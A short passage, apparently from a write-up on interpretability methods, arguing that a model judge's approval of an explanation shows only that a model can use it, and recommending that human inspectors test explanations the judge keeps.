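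Even a model judge that passes this control shows only that a model can use the explanation. Like the reconstructors that learned to use garbled descriptions, the judge might accept an explanation that people can't read. An engineer can use a model judge to discard explanations that the model can't use, then test the rest on inspectors.
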